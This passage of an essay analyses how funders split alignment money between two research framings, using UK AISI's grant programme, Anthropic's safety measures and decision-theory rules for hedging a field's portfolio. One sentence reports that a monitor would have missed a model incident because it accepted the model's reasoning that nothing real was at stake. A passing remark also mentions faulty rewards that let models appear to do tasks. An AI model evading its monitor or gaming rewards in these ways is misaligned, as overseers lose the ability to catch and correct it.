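The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, one of the larger public programmes. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. The average grant would be £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects, but a second round is planned.

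The three projects the institute highlights are hard to sort into A and B. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make it easier to predict which solution a training run will reach, which is close to B. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around deployed AI systems, which is closer to oversight and so to A. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its developers hope to make the system's reasoning easier to inspect and to reduce the risk of hidden agendas, so the project belongs partly to both.

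The institute doesn't state a decision rule. It says it funds so many fields because progress on alignment needs a multidisciplinary effort. That suggests the projects are worth more together than apart, which is a reason to diversify even when the probabilities are known. Its published criteria concern each proposal's own merits, which looks more like maximising expected value with diminishing returns than an ambiguity-averse rule. A cautious funder would also ask whether a proposal would succeed where the others fail. The moderation board may consider this, but the criteria don't include it.

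Judging proposals one at a time also lets applicants influence the split. Suppose 70 of the 101 full proposals had been about A and 31 about B, with no difference in quality between the two groups. Choosing 60 on merit would give A about 42 grants, or 69% of the money if the grants were equal in size, whatever anyone believed about p. The programme would then resemble the savers who divide their pensions evenly among whatever funds their employer offers.

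Philanthropic funders differ in how far they rely on numbers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to a stated rule, since its evaluators draw curves showing the value of additional money, much as someone maximising expected value would. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving distrusts such calculations for rival moral views, and a funder who felt the same about framings of alignment would be unlikely to set a budget from a single value of p.

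AI companies divide staff and computing power as well as money. Anthropic's 2026 posts describe measures for a world where alignment is manageable and for one where it is very hard. Repairs to training are probably the most useful measures if alignment is manageable. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. Monitoring and secure test environments are meant to limit the damage if the repairs are not enough, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic also supports a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, which would matter most if alignment proves very hard.

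This can be read as a form of robust decision-making, because the later measures are meant to work when the earlier ones fail. The freeze and the discarded training also resemble the triggers in an adaptive plan. But Anthropic doesn't claim to follow such a rule. Its monitors also share a weakness with the models they watch. One new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

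### One grant in a field of other grants

The funder in the example has so far controlled the whole budget, but most real funders add a small amount to money that others have already committed. Lara Buchak points out that other people's giving is part of the gamble. Buchak imagines a risk-averse donor with $200 and two charities that look equally good but may succeed in different circumstances. If nobody else were giving, the donor would divide the money. If others have already given charity A at least $200 more than charity B, the donor should give everything to B, because that hedges the bet that all the donors are making together. Buchak adds that if many people are giving to A, an ambiguity-averse donor can reduce the overall ambiguity by giving to B.

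In the two-framing example, suppose a small funder has 10% of the field's money and other funders have already given 80% of the total to A and 10% to B. The table shows how much of the small funder's grant goes to A under several rules, using the usual range of 0.25 to 0.75 and a best guess of 0.50.

| Rule | A's share of the grant, straight-line returns | A's share of the grant, diminishing returns |
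|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100% | 0% |
| Maxmin expected utility, judging outcomes | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax regret over the field's whole budget | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax regret over the funder's own grant | 67% | 47% |
| Maxmin expected utility, judging the funder's own difference | 33% | 57% |

A cautious funder who cares about the outcome gives everything to B. This diversifies the field, moving the split of all money given to A and B from about 89/11 to 80/20. With diminishing returns, a funder who isn't cautious does the same, because 80/20 is the best split for the field at p = 0.50. Caution makes a difference here only with linear returns, when a funder maximising expected value would give still more to A.

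The last two rows differ from the others because they hedge only the funder's own grant and ignore the rest of the field's money. A funder divides its grant if it compares the grant only with other ways of spending the same money, or if it wants to be confident that it made a difference itself. In both cases the funder's own portfolio is more balanced, but the field stays more heavily committed to A than if the funder had given everything to B.

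To hedge the field, a funder has to know how the field divides its money, and a sum like £27 million doesn't show how much goes to each framing. Company spending makes the total even harder to estimate. AI companies have a commercial reason to fix faulty rewards, since customers want models that do the task instead of appearing to. If these fixes to training count as work on A, the field may already lean heavily towards A, and outside funders should favour B. But companies also study how models reason internally, which is largely work on B, and few outsiders can see how much they spend on either.

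The estimate needs to be fairly accurate. With diminishing returns and a best guess of 0.50 for p, a funder who has 10% of the money and maximises expected value gives everything to B if the others have given A at least 89% of their money, and everything to A if they have given A 78% or less. For a funder who minimises regret over the whole field's budget, the thresholds are 71% and 60%. If the others have given A 75%, the first funder therefore backs A and the second backs B. Counting existing grants by framing could settle what each funder should do, even if nobody learned more about p.
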